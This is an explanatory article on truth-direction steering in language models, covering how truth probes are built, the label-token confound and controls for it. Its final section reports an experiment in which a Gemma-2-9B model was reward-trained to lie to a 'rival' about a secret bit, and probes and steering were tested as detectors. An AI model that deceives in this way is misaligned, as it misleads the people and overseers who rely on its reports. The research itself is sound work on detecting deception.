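# Truth-direction steering: from True/False prompts to free-form answers

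## How a truth direction is found and made to flip a True/False answer

A truth direction is a vector inside a language model along which true statements differ from false ones. Adding it to the model's activations while the model reads a false statement can make the model label that statement "TRUE". It is much less clear whether this also changes the model's open answers, chains of reasoning or series of actions when nobody asks for a verdict, or only raises the probability of the label.

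### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In between, it keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. This vector starts out as a stored code for the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on that one position alone. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer,

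$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) work mostly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has 32 layers, and at each layer its residual stream has a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token position. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 vectors, and researchers have to choose which ones to search for truth. Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so vectors before the end of a statement can't reflect the whole statement, and researchers usually read the vector at the last token.

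The usual tool for reading it is a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a guess about some property of the text. Poulis and colleagues use a linear one,

$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the activation minus the average activation, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks $w$ so that the guesses fit the labels. They then define $w$ as the truth direction at that layer.

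A probe that classifies well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the later layers use it. Steering tests whether they do by replacing $x$ with $x + \theta$ for some chosen vector $\theta$, running the remaining layers as usual, and checking whether the output changes.

### Statements with nothing to argue about

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran the experiment on which the later studies build. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Other groups had trained truth probes before them, but Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out that some of these probes broke down on something as basic as the word "not". Those probes may have tracked a feature that merely went along with truth in the training sentences. Marks and Tegmark responded with deliberately dull datasets. Each curated set has one template and one topic, and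 the models very likely know the answers:

- `cities` places a city in a country, as in "The city of Lima is in Peru". It covers cities of more than 500,000 people, with one true and one false version for each. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" is not especially likely to be true.
- `neg_cities` has the same sentences with "not" in them.
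- `sp_en_trans` pairs a Spanish word with an English translation, right in half of the cases and random in the other half. Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the list by hand and deleted the ambiguous ones.
- `larger_than` compares two number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine, in 1,980 sentences. A mirror set, `smaller_than`, does the same with "smaller".

The negated set helps distinguish truth from likelihood. Language models predict likely text, so a supposed truth vector might really be a vector for likely text. The truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it correlate at 0.85 in `cities` and 0.95 in `sp_en_trans`. Negation reverses the correlation, to −0.63 in `neg_cities`. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe that classifies both `cities` and `neg_cities`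 correctly therefore cannot be relying on likelihood alone.

### Which activations decide the answer

To find where in the model to look, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Their prompt gives two solved examples, a true statement about Tokyo followed by TRUE and a false one about Hanoi followed by FALSE, and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true.

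They first ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved the residual stream at every position and layer. Then they ran it repeatedly on the Chicago prompt, each time replacing one vector with the saved vector from the same position and layer, and recorded $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ for the next token. If replacing a vector raises this difference, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

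In LLaMA-2-13B, three clusters of vectors had a large effect. One probably encodes the city, Chicago or Toronto. Another already contains the answer, since tokens like "true", "True" and "TRUE" scored highest when Marks and Tegmark applied the model's final decoding step directly to its vectors. The third cluster lies between these two, over the last word of the statement and the period after it.

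Marks and Tegmark chose this end-of-statement cluster. Changing the city vectors would in effect swap the subject of the sentence, and adding a vector to the answer cluster could write "TRUE" directly into the output. The vectors over the period come after the model has processed the whole statement but before the words "This statement is:". Because of this position, and because patching these vectors changes the verdict, Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that they represent whether the statement is true. They try to test this hypothesis in the rest of their paper.

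### The difference of two averages

The direction itself takes very little computation. Marks and Tegmark fed the model bare statements, with no examples and no request for a verdict, and took the vector over the closing period (at layer 15 in the 13B model). They averaged these vectors over the true statements to get $\mu^+$, averaged them over the false statements to get $\mu^-$, and subtracted:

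$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This is the difference-in-means direction, also called the mass-mean direction. It requires no training. Anything that varies independently of truth, such as a city's continent, tends to average out.

A feature that correlates with truth in a particular dataset does not average out. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association": Beijing is more closely associated with China than with Peru, whether or not any sentence about them is true. True statements pair associated names in `cities`, while false statements do so in `neg_cities`. If $t$ is the part of the difference of means that comes from truth and $a$ is the part that comes from association, the difference is roughly $t + a$ on `cities` and $t - a$ on `neg_cities`. Pooling the two sets in equal amounts leaves $t$, which is the argument for computing the direction from both.

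There is good evidence that something like $a$ exists. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, `cities` and `neg_cities` separate along opposite directions. Further up, the two directions are at right angles, and in later layers they line up. Poulis and colleagues find the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using trained probes. A probe trained on plain city statements is nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 it classifies the negated versions almost exactly backwards. It starts to get both right only in the middle layers. So a probe can be highly accurate on its own dataset and still have learned something other than truth.

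Truth directions also emerge at later layers when a statement takes more work to check. Poulis and colleagues find this for arithmetic and for statements that count how many cities in a list are in a given country. They also find that telling the model to assess correctness changes the geometry of the directions. Both findings make it less accurate to speak of *the* truth direction of a model without naming a layer and a prompt.

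### Why logistic regression finds a different vector

The more common way to get a direction is to train a logistic regression probe, $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, and use its weight vector $w$. This vector generally differs from the one connecting the centres of the two classes, because logistic regression is trained to find the best boundary between them.

In a two-dimensional example, the average true statement is at $(1, 0)$ and the average false one is at $(-1, 0)$, so truth runs along the first axis. A feature unrelated to truth shifts individual statements along the diagonal $(1, 1)$. The true statements then form a slanted band through $(1, 0)$ and the false ones form a parallel band through $(-1, 0)$, and the two bands overlap in their first coordinate. The widest-margin boundary runs between the bands and parallel to them. The probe vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so it points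 along $(1, -1)$, 45 degrees away from the difference of means, $(2, 0)$.

The vector $(1, -1)$ is the better classifier here because it ignores the diagonal feature and so separates the classes perfectly. But adding it to an activation also changes that feature. Since $(1, -1) = (2, 0) - (1, 1)$, it moves a false statement to the true side and lowers the diagonal feature, which is unrelated to truth, by one unit. Adding the difference of means changes truth and leaves the diagonal feature as it was.

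Marks and Tegmark describe the same geometry in general terms. They also prove that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and opposite means, logistic regression converges to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for how the features vary together. This correction helps place the boundary between the classes, but it also tilts the vector away from $\theta$. Only an intervention can show which vector the later layers respond to.

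### Steering the label

For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark went back to a prompt that elicits a verdict. It opens with two examples from the Spanish set: the claim that "fruta" means "goat", labelled FALSE, and the claim that "carne" means "meat", labelled TRUE. The statement under test comes next, followed by "This statement is:". The model's next token, called the label token, gives the verdict.

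The direction may come from `cities` or `larger_than`, but the test statements always come from `sp_en_trans`. This setup is demanding because a vector that Marks and Tegmark computed from bare sentences about geography has to change the model's True/False answers about Spanish vocabulary, in a prompt format they didn't use to compute it.

They also needed a rule for the dose, the size of the vector they add. Otherwise one method could beat another simply by pushing harder. They scaled each direction so that

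$$p(\mu^- + \theta) = p(\mu^+),$$

where $p$ is the probe that belongs to the direction. In words: by the probe's own measure, adding $\theta$ turns the average false statement into the average true one. The difference of means satisfies this without any rescaling, since $\mu^- + (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ is just $\mu^+$. In the toy case above, $(1, -1)$ is also already the right length for logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark then added $\theta$ to every vector in the end-of-statement cluster for false statements, and subtracted it for true ones.

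The outcome is the normalized indirect effect, or NIE. Let $PD$ stand for $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, averaged over many statements. $PD^+$ is its value on true statements, $PD^-$ its value on false ones, and an asterisk marks the value after steering. For turning false into true, and true into false, the NIEs are

$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}.$$

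Suppose, with invented numbers, that $PD$ averages 0.80 on true statements and −0.60 on false ones, a gap of 1.40. If adding the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.59, a rise of 1.19, the NIE is 1.19/1.40 = 0.85. If subtracting the vector lowers the average for true statements to −0.56, a drop of 1.36, the NIE is 1.36/1.40 = 0.97. An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones.

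The NIE is a ratio of averages, so it doesn't show how sure the model was initially. If the averages had been 0.10 and −0.10, an NIE of 0.85 would mean a move from −0.10 to 0.07, which few people would describe as making the model treat a falsehood as true. The NIE also doesn't show the share of individual statements whose label flipped.

### What the interventions found

Marks and Tegmark report the following NIEs for LLaMA-2-13B, with false-to-true first and true-to-false second. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues, searches for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. It needs paired statements, so it has no entry for the single datasets.

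| Statements behind the direction | Difference in means | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cities` | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | – |
| `cities` + `neg_cities` | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.73 |
| `larger_than` | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | – |
| `larger_than` + `smaller_than` | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.17 |

With the two city sets together, the difference of means closes 85% of the gap in one direction and 97% in the other. Logistic regression closes 33% and 52% on the same data, although both kinds of probe classify the Spanish statements about equally well. Perhaps most surprisingly, the `larger_than` vector, which comes entirely from sentences comparing number words, closes more than 70% of the gap for Spanish translations. The two sets share no topic that could explain this.

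In the table, adding the opposite statements helps for cities, as the argument about association predicts, but for number comparisons it cuts the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the pooled data give a more accurate probe on the Spanish set. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it. They also found that a direction derived from likely and unlikely text with no truth value shifted the labels considerably, possibly because truth and likelihood nearly coincide in `sp_en_trans`.

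In the 70B model, the methods' results are closer together. With both city sets, the difference of means reaches 0.81 and 0.95, logistic regression 0.61 and 1.00, and CCS 0.55 and 0.96. A few values exceed 1, up to 1.03, meaning steered true statements came out slightly more FALSE than genuine falsehoods. The 70B results call for some caution because, in the patching experiments, this model gathered information over the closing period for `cities` but not for `sp_en_trans`, the test set. The intervention still works there, so the states over the period must matter somehow, but the explanation of why it works fits the 13B model better.

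### Repeating it, and finding more than one direction

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reran the LLaMA-2-13B experiment to try out their open-source framework for this kind of research. They computed the difference of means at layer 14 from both city sets and added it at the two positions around the final period, in layers 8 to 14. Their NIEs of 0.88 and 0.98 closely match the original 0.85 and 0.97. Their probe accuracies agree less closely, differing by up to about 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. The rerun rules out a slip in the original code, but because it uses the same model, statements and outcome, it adds nothing on how to interpret the effect.

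Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested on newer models whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant alters its truth direction. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two further-trained versions. For each of six datasets, they computed a difference of means from the other five and added or subtracted it at full size. The base model's direction steered the assistant models about as well as their own directions did, with effects of 0.66 to 0.92 across datasets. The direction seems to form in pre-training and survive later training.

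Du and colleagues' effect size differs from the NIE because they divide the change by the distance to complete certainty, $1 - PD^-$, while Marks and Tegmark divide by the distance to the average true statement. In the invented example above, the same shift of 1.19 would score 1.19/1.60 = 0.74 instead of 0.85. Du and colleagues also computed their vector at the last token of a prompt that asks for a verdict, where the model produces the label. A vector from there may carry the upcoming word as well as the truth of the statement. Marks and Tegmark's choice of the closing period was suited to avoid this mixture.

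If one direction flips the verdict, it does not follow that only one does. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, went looking for more in five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They asked the models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, animals and chemical elements. Instead of averaging activations, they let an optimiser search for up to five vectors at right angles to each other. The search rewards a vector $v$ on three counts:

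1. Adding $v$ on false statements should produce "Yes".
2. Ablating $v$ on true statements should produce "No". Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the vector, $x \leftarrow x - v v^\top x$ for a $v$ of length 1.
3. Ordinary text should stay the same. Yu and colleagues measured this on 30-token continuations of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

The set is called a "cone" because it includes every combination of the vectors with non-negative weights, and these mixtures should also flip the answer. Yu and colleagues tested 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured the share of correctly answered prompts that the model got wrong after ablation. With one to five vectors, this share is 100% for Qwen2.5-7B and at least 97% for Gemma-2-9B. Smaller models support fewer vectors. In Gemma-2-2B, the share drops from 100% with two vectors to 27%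 with five.

Yu and colleagues also compared these vectors with the difference of means. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.23 with it, and the others have a similarity of zero to about eight decimal places. They conclude that the difference of means captures just one facet of how the model represents truth. The zeros are weak support for this, because random vectors with a few thousand entries typically overlap by one or two hundredths, and an overlap a million times smaller looks like the result of a constraint in the search. The vectors do flip the answer, but this has two possible explanations. Truth may occupy several dimensions, or a choice between two words could be so easy to change that an optimiser with thousands of dimensions to work in will find many ways to do it. In either case, success at flipping the answer does not single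 out one vector as the model's representation of truth.

### One word as the outcome

All of these steering results are based on the probabilities of two words. Marks and Tegmark, Bayat Makou and colleagues, and Du and colleagues compare TRUE with FALSE at a single position. Yu and colleagues exclude all other tokens, so the model can only output "Yes" or "No". They tried other word pairs, such as "true" and "false", and saw no significant difference. When they lifted the restriction, the steered models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein", which is evidence against the effect being specific to one English token, though the models were still judging statements that someone else had written.

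Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the truth or falsehood of a declarative sentence. They exclude correct question answering, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense. Their experiments never ask a steered model to name the country. The only longer text in any of these steering experiments is the Alpaca continuations. Yu and colleagues picked prompts for these that were unlikely to raise factual disputes, and their search favoured vectors that left the text unchanged.

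## Whether steering changes the judged truth or only the label word

When a steered model labels a false statement TRUE, it may have come to treat the statement as true, or it may only be more likely to write the word "TRUE". The label alone doesn't show which happened, an ambiguity called the label-token confound.

### Two routes from a vector to a label

A little algebra separates the two possibilities. Take the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses the label. Write $h$ for the residual stream there after the last layer, and $u_T$ and $u_F$ for the output vectors of "TRUE" and "FALSE", the rows of the final matrix that produce the scores of these two tokens. If the model computed its scores straight from $h$, the score of "TRUE" would be $u_T \cdot h$. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which drops out of their ratio:

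$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})} = (u_T - u_F)\cdot h.$$

Now add a vector $v$ to the stream at this position, some layers before the end. Every layer adds its output to what is already there, so $v$ reaches the end intact. The later layers also see a different input and produce different outputs. With $r$ for the total difference in those outputs, the final stream is $h + v + r$, and the log-odds change by

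$$\underbrace{(u_T - u_F)\cdot v}_{\text{direct}} \; + \; \underbrace{(u_T - u_F)\cdot r}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

The direct part depends only on $v$ and the two output vectors, so it would be the same for any prompt, even one with no statement in it. Only the indirect part can reflect a change in how the model judges the statement, but it can also include other effects, such as $v$ causing a later layer to make "TRUE" more likely whatever the statement is.

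LLaMA models, like most current ones, also normalize the stream before the final matrix. They divide it by $s(h)$, the root mean square of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned weight. With those weights folded into the output vectors, and $c$ for the resulting difference between "TRUE" and "FALSE", the log-odds are $c \cdot h / s(h)$. If the outputs of the later layers stay fixed, the direct part becomes

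$$D = \frac{c\cdot(h+v)}{s(h+v)} - \frac{c\cdot h}{s(h)}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose $c \cdot h = 1$ and $s(h) = 2$, so the log-odds start at $1/2 = 0.5$. Suppose also that adding a vector $v$ with $c \cdot v = 3$ lengthens the stream and raises $s$ to 2.5. The log-odds become $(1+3)/2.5 = 1.6$. The direct part of the change is $1.6 - 0.5 = 1.1$, whereas dividing $c \cdot v$ by the old $s$ would give $3/2 = 1.5$.

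For a small $v$, expanding $D$ shows that only the component of $v$ perpendicular to $h$ matters, because the division cancels any change in the length of $h$. For a very large $v$, the log-odds approach $c \cdot v / s(v)$, so the direct part levels off as the steering strength increases.

Each layer also normalizes its input, so a vector's influence depends on the layer where it is added. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured a median stream length of 83 at layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B and 860 at layer 40. A vector of length 40 is nearly half as long as the stream at layer 8 but under 5% of its length at layer 40. At an early layer, such a vector can strongly affect what the next layers compute while directly contributing little to the label.

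### Four readings of a flipped label

The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the gap in label probabilities between true and false statements that steering closes. It does not show whether steering changes the judged truth or only the label word. For example, suppose a model's log-odds for "TRUE" are +1 on every true statement and −1 on every false one, and a vector unrelated to truth adds 2 nats to those log-odds on any prompt. (A nat is one unit of natural-log odds, so 2 nats multiply the odds by about 7.4.) Adding the vector raises the false statements to the level of the true ones, and subtracting it lowers the true statements to the level of the false ones, so the NIE is 1 in both directions.

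Besides judged truth or the label word, a vector could change general assent, a tendency to agree in whatever form the prompt offers, such as "TRUE", "Yes" or "correct". It could also change plausibility, meaning how expected the text is to the model, if the model then treats expected text as true. The table shows the answer each reading predicts for a false statement with the vector added. With reversed labels, the prompt instructs the model to write FALSE for true statements and TRUE for false ones.

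| What the vector changes | Normal labels | Reversed labels | "Is this statement false?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | TRUE | FALSE | No |
| Preference for the word "TRUE" | TRUE | TRUE | no clear prediction |
| General assent | TRUE | TRUE | Yes |
| Plausibility of the text | TRUE | FALSE | No |

Results with normal labels, even strong ones, fit all four readings. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) steered several models along difference-in-means directions, with and without added context in the prompt, and used string matching to count how often the label switched. It switched in almost all cases for every model except Qwen, and on one dataset Qwen's labels also switched every time. Yu and colleagues' steered models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein", which counts against a preference for one English word but fits general assent as well as it fits truth.

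Truth and plausibility have the same entries throughout, so changing the labels or the question won't distinguish them. That requires statements that are plausible but false or implausible but true.

### What the original experiment already rules out

Marks and Tegmark's experiment rules out the simplest form of the confound because their vector comes from statements without a verdict prompt. Nothing in that input would have led the model to prepare the word "TRUE" or "FALSE".

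They also added $v$ at the end of the statement, several tokens before the label. Each position has its own residual stream, so $v$ is never added directly to the stream that produces the label, and the direct part is zero. The whole effect must pass through attention from the end of the statement to later positions.

But attention can also relay a mere preference for a label word. Suppose an attention head at the label position puts weight $a$ on the period, and a matrix $W$ describes what the head copies from there. Adding $v$ over the period then changes the head's output by roughly $aWv$, which shifts the log-odds by roughly $a\,(c \cdot Wv)/s$. This is the same kind of constant shift as before, except that it passes through attention, and it involves no judgement about the statement. Because $v$ is added upstream, it can't write the label by itself, but we still don't know which feature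 in $v$ the later layers turn into "TRUE".

### A vector from text that is neither true nor false

One of Marks and Tegmark's baselines shows that this feature need not be truth. Their `likely` dataset has 10,000 pieces of text that make no factual claim. Each ends with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable token according to LLaMA-13B. The difference of means between these two groups is therefore a vector for expected versus unexpected endings, computed without truth labels.

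This vector is a poor classifier of truth. It does well on the Spanish translations, where likely statements are nearly always true, but worse than chance on datasets where the likelier statements tend to be false. Yet in LLaMA-2-13B it reached NIEs of 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false. The false-to-true NIE is about the same as for the `larger_than` vector. It is far higher than for the vector from `larger_than` and `smaller_than` together, although probes trained on that pair classify more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

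In the 70B model, the `likely` vector closes 68% of the gap from false to true, about as much as the number-comparison vectors and more than `cities` alone (58%). From true to false, it closes only 27%, while every difference-of-means vector computed from labelled statements closes at least 89%.

Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions. If the close match between truth and likelihood in the Spanish set explains it, an NIE of 0.7 on this test set is not, by itself, evidence that a vector represents truth. The lopsided 70B result better supports the truth interpretation, because likelihood doesn't seem to explain how the truth vectors affect true statements. Differences in steering dose make the comparison slightly less clear, since Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule does not make the vectors equally long. Their main results also don't include a random vector of matching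 length.

Steering negated Spanish statements would be more informative. In `neg_sp_en_trans`, truth and log probability correlate at −0.89, so a model that labels these statements correctly can't be relying on likelihood. The `likely` vector should have little effect, or the opposite effect, while a truth vector should work as before. Marks and Tegmark report interventions only on the affirmative set.

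### Reversing the labels

The most direct control for the label word is to reverse its meaning. The prompt tells the model to answer FALSE if the statement is true and TRUE if it is false, and the experimenter adds the same vector to the same statements. Let $t$ be the push that the vector exerts through the judged truth of the statement, and $\ell$ its push on the word "TRUE" as such, both in nats of log-odds for "TRUE" over "FALSE". If the two simply add up, steering shifts the log-odds by $t + \ell$ under normal labels. Under reversed labels, a statement that seems truer calls for "FALSE", so the shift is $-t + \ell$. Therefore

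$$t = \frac{\text{normal} - \text{reversed}}{2}, \qquad \ell = \frac{\text{normal} + \text{reversed}}{2}.$$

Suppose steering shifts the output towards "TRUE" by 2.0 nats under normal labels and by 1.2 nats under reversed ones. The truth part is then $(2.0 - 1.2)/2 = 0.4$ and the label part is $(2.0 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6$, so the label word accounts for four fifths of the effect under normal labels. If the shift under reversed labels were −1.2 nats instead, the truth part would be 1.6 and the label part 0.4.

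This only works if the unsteered model can follow the reversed rule. Suppose it follows the rule on a share $q$ of the prompts and uses the ordinary meaning of the label words on the rest. The average reversed shift is then $-(2q-1)t + \ell$, and the formulas give $qt$ for the truth part and $\ell + (1-q)t$ for the label part. If the model never followed the reversed rule, the shift would be 2.0 nats under both prompts and the computed truth part would be zero, no matter how much the vector had changed the model's judgement. Experimenters therefore need to report the unsteered accuracy under both rules, or keep only the statements that the unsteered model gets right under both.

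Additivity is also an assumption. Poulis and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt change the geometry of truth directions, so a vector that captures truth well under the normal rule might do so less well under the reversed rule.

A limited search turned up no published experiment that reverses or neutralizes the labels while steering along a direction from true and false statements. The nearest is a test of steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). It assigns the correct answer to either of two arbitrary output labels, 0 and 1, without changing the underlying task. With $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the changes that steering makes to the margin of label 0 over label 1 under the two assignments,

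$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

These have the same form as $t$ and $\ell$. $S$ follows the role the prompt gives a label, and $T$ stays with the label itself. Across seven directions in Qwen2.5-7B, $S$ averages −0.315 (95% interval −0.391 to −0.236) and $T$ averages −1.094. Across five directions in Llama-3.1-8B, $S$ averages −0.250 (−0.278 to −0.218) and $T$ averages 0.225.

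A vector that worked as a general signal for "the correct answer" would have a positive $S$, so the negative values are fairly strong evidence against this interpretation. Without steering, Qwen follows the assigned mapping on 93.3% of the pairs, but Llama does so on only 70.3%. By the argument about $q$, these failures should pull $S$ towards zero without changing its sign. $S$ is indeed more negative in both models when the analysis is restricted to pairs that they solve under both mappings. It is unclear how much of this carries over to truth directions, but the result shows that the control is practical and that a vector can fail it.

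### Arbitrary labels and edited vectors

With arbitrary labels, the model might answer K for true and L for false on one prompt and the other way round on the next. The direct part of a vector's effect favours one of the letters, so over a balanced set of assignments it helps the verdict "true" as often as it hurts it, and averages out. Neither letter expresses agreement, so a general bias toward words like "TRUE" and "Yes" doesn't favour either one.

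Models can have trouble judging statements when the answer labels are arbitrary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, had 16 open models judge statements by choosing a numbered option. On statements about cities, chat models seemed to do worse when the option numbers were shuffled, and the answers of the base Gemma and Mistral models barely correlated with the truth. We would learn little about such a model's truth direction by steering it under arbitrary labels.

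Another approach is to leave the prompt alone and edit the vector. Subtracting the component of $v$ along $c$,

$$v' = v - \frac{c\cdot v}{c\cdot c}\,c,$$

makes $c \cdot v' = 0$. The formula for $D$ then leaves log-odds of $c \cdot h / s(h + v')$ on the direct route, which have the same sign as before. So $v'$ can shrink an existing preference by lengthening the stream, but it cannot reverse one directly. If the label still flips, the later layers must have done it. They may of course have done it by turning some other component of $v'$ into the word "TRUE", which this control does not exclude.

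Jayabahu applied the same idea to a probe instead of a steering vector, removing the direction that separates the two answer tokens and then retraining the probe on the edited activations. The probe's score barely changed, going from 0.998 to 0.997 in one model and staying at 0.000 in another. So the probe did not depend on that one output direction, but steering still might.

### Comparing a correct ending with random tokens

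Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure steering's effect on an answer instead of a True/False verdict, using a method they call Contrastive Token Intervention. They cut a statement just before the words that make it true or false, leaving, for example, "The city of Riga is in", and add the vector at the last token of this fragment. They then measure the log probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random sequence with the same number of tokens.

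The random tokens are there to catch disturbances that affect all words. For each ending, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad record the change $\Delta$ from the unsteered model, once after adding the vector and once after subtracting it, and fit

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 P + \beta_3\, C P + \varepsilon.$$

Here $C$ is 1 for the correct ending and 0 for the random one, and $P$ is 1 for adding and 0 for subtracting. This is a difference-in-differences model, because the coefficient of interest is one difference minus another:

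$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_{\text{correct}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{correct}}^{-}) - (\Delta_{\text{random}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{random}}^{-}).$$

As an invented example, if the log probability of "Latvia" changes by +0.5 and −0.3 and that of the random ending by +0.2 and −0.1, the differences are 0.8 and 0.3, so $\beta_3 = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If the vector changed both log probabilities equally, $\beta_3$ would be zero.

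Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the absolute value of $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation of the fit. They call the result the normalized interaction effect, also abbreviated NIE, but it can't be compared with Marks and Tegmark's figures because it isn't a share of a gap. They tested four kinds of direction on 16 models and three datasets (cities, medicines and word definitions), or 48 model-dataset pairs, at doses of one and three standard deviations of each probe's scores. TTPD, a method by Bürger and colleagues, models truth separately from whether a statement is negated. The SVM is a standard linear classifier. sAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, learns from all tokens of a statement, not just the last.

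| Direction | Effect at dose 1 | Effect at dose 3 | Significant combinations at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| SVM | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

These directions clearly do something beyond promoting the word "TRUE", since neither "TRUE" nor "FALSE" is among the endings. Their effect is less clear because the absolute value hides its sign. A vector that made correct endings less likely when added would score as well as one that made them more likely, and both can pass the significance test. Averages of absolute values also stay above zero when there is no real effect, so the counts in the last column are better evidence than the effect sizes.

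A vector for likely text, rather than for truth, could also pass this test, because "Latvia" is both the true ending and far more likely than a random token sequence. Comparing it with a false ending that fits the sentence, such as "Estonia", would be a stricter test.

The difference in means comes last, although the same kind of vector was by far the best at flipping labels in Marks and Tegmark's 13B experiment. This would be expected if a good part of that success was specific to labels. But the two studies also differ in their models, their doses and where they intervene. In particular, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the difference in means from the ends of complete statements and add it to an incomplete one, before there is anything to judge.

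### When truth and the expected answer coincide in the training data

The confound can also arise earlier, from the examples used to compute a direction. If the true answer is also the answer the task calls for in every example, the resulting vector could represent either truth or the required answer. Jayabahu studies this with a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial so that no letter consistently stands for a particular answer.

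On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On rival trials they are opposites, so a probe trained only on ally trials can appear to fail there. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals every time, and scored probes on it by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0 (chance is 0.5). At the final layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that training had taught the model to hide the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. The two probe vectors are nearly parallel in the early layers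 and about 57 degrees apart at layer 32 of 42.

Jayabahu then steered with these vectors at the position where the model chooses its letter. At small doses, up to 8.6% of the median length of the stream, the mixed-trial vector had no visible effect. The reward-trained model gave no truthful answer in 1,000 rival trials at any of these doses. It gave none without steering either, so steering could not have lowered the rate.

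The measure is also coarse, because it only records which of the two letters is more probable. Steering that raised the log-odds of the truthful letter from −8 to −3 would leave the rate at zero. Results from a second model, which lied because its prompt told it to, are more informative. It answered about 20% of rival trials truthfully before steering, and the rate stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% over an eightfold range of doses.

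Larger doses did change answers in the instructed model. At layer 32, Jayabahu steered in both directions with doses of up to 1.37 times the median length of the stream. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers then ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 with the mixed-trial vector and from 0.161 to 0.929 with the ally-trial vector. In the reward-trained model, the mixed-trial vector changed at most 2 of 1,000 answers at doses of up to 1.35 times the median length. The mixed-trial vector is therefore the more accurate probe for truth but the weaker one for steering, which is a problem for choosing steering vectors by probe accuracy.

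Rival trials work much like reversed labels, since a model that takes the bit to be 1 should report 0. If a vector changed the bit the model starts from, and the model then worked out its lie, adding the vector should have produced more 0s. But in the instructed model, both vectors produced more 1s. The ally-trial vector did the same in a Qwen2.5-14B model that had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The rate of truthful answers rose from 0.526 to 0.689 when the bit was 1 and fell from 0.186 to 0.114 when it was 0.

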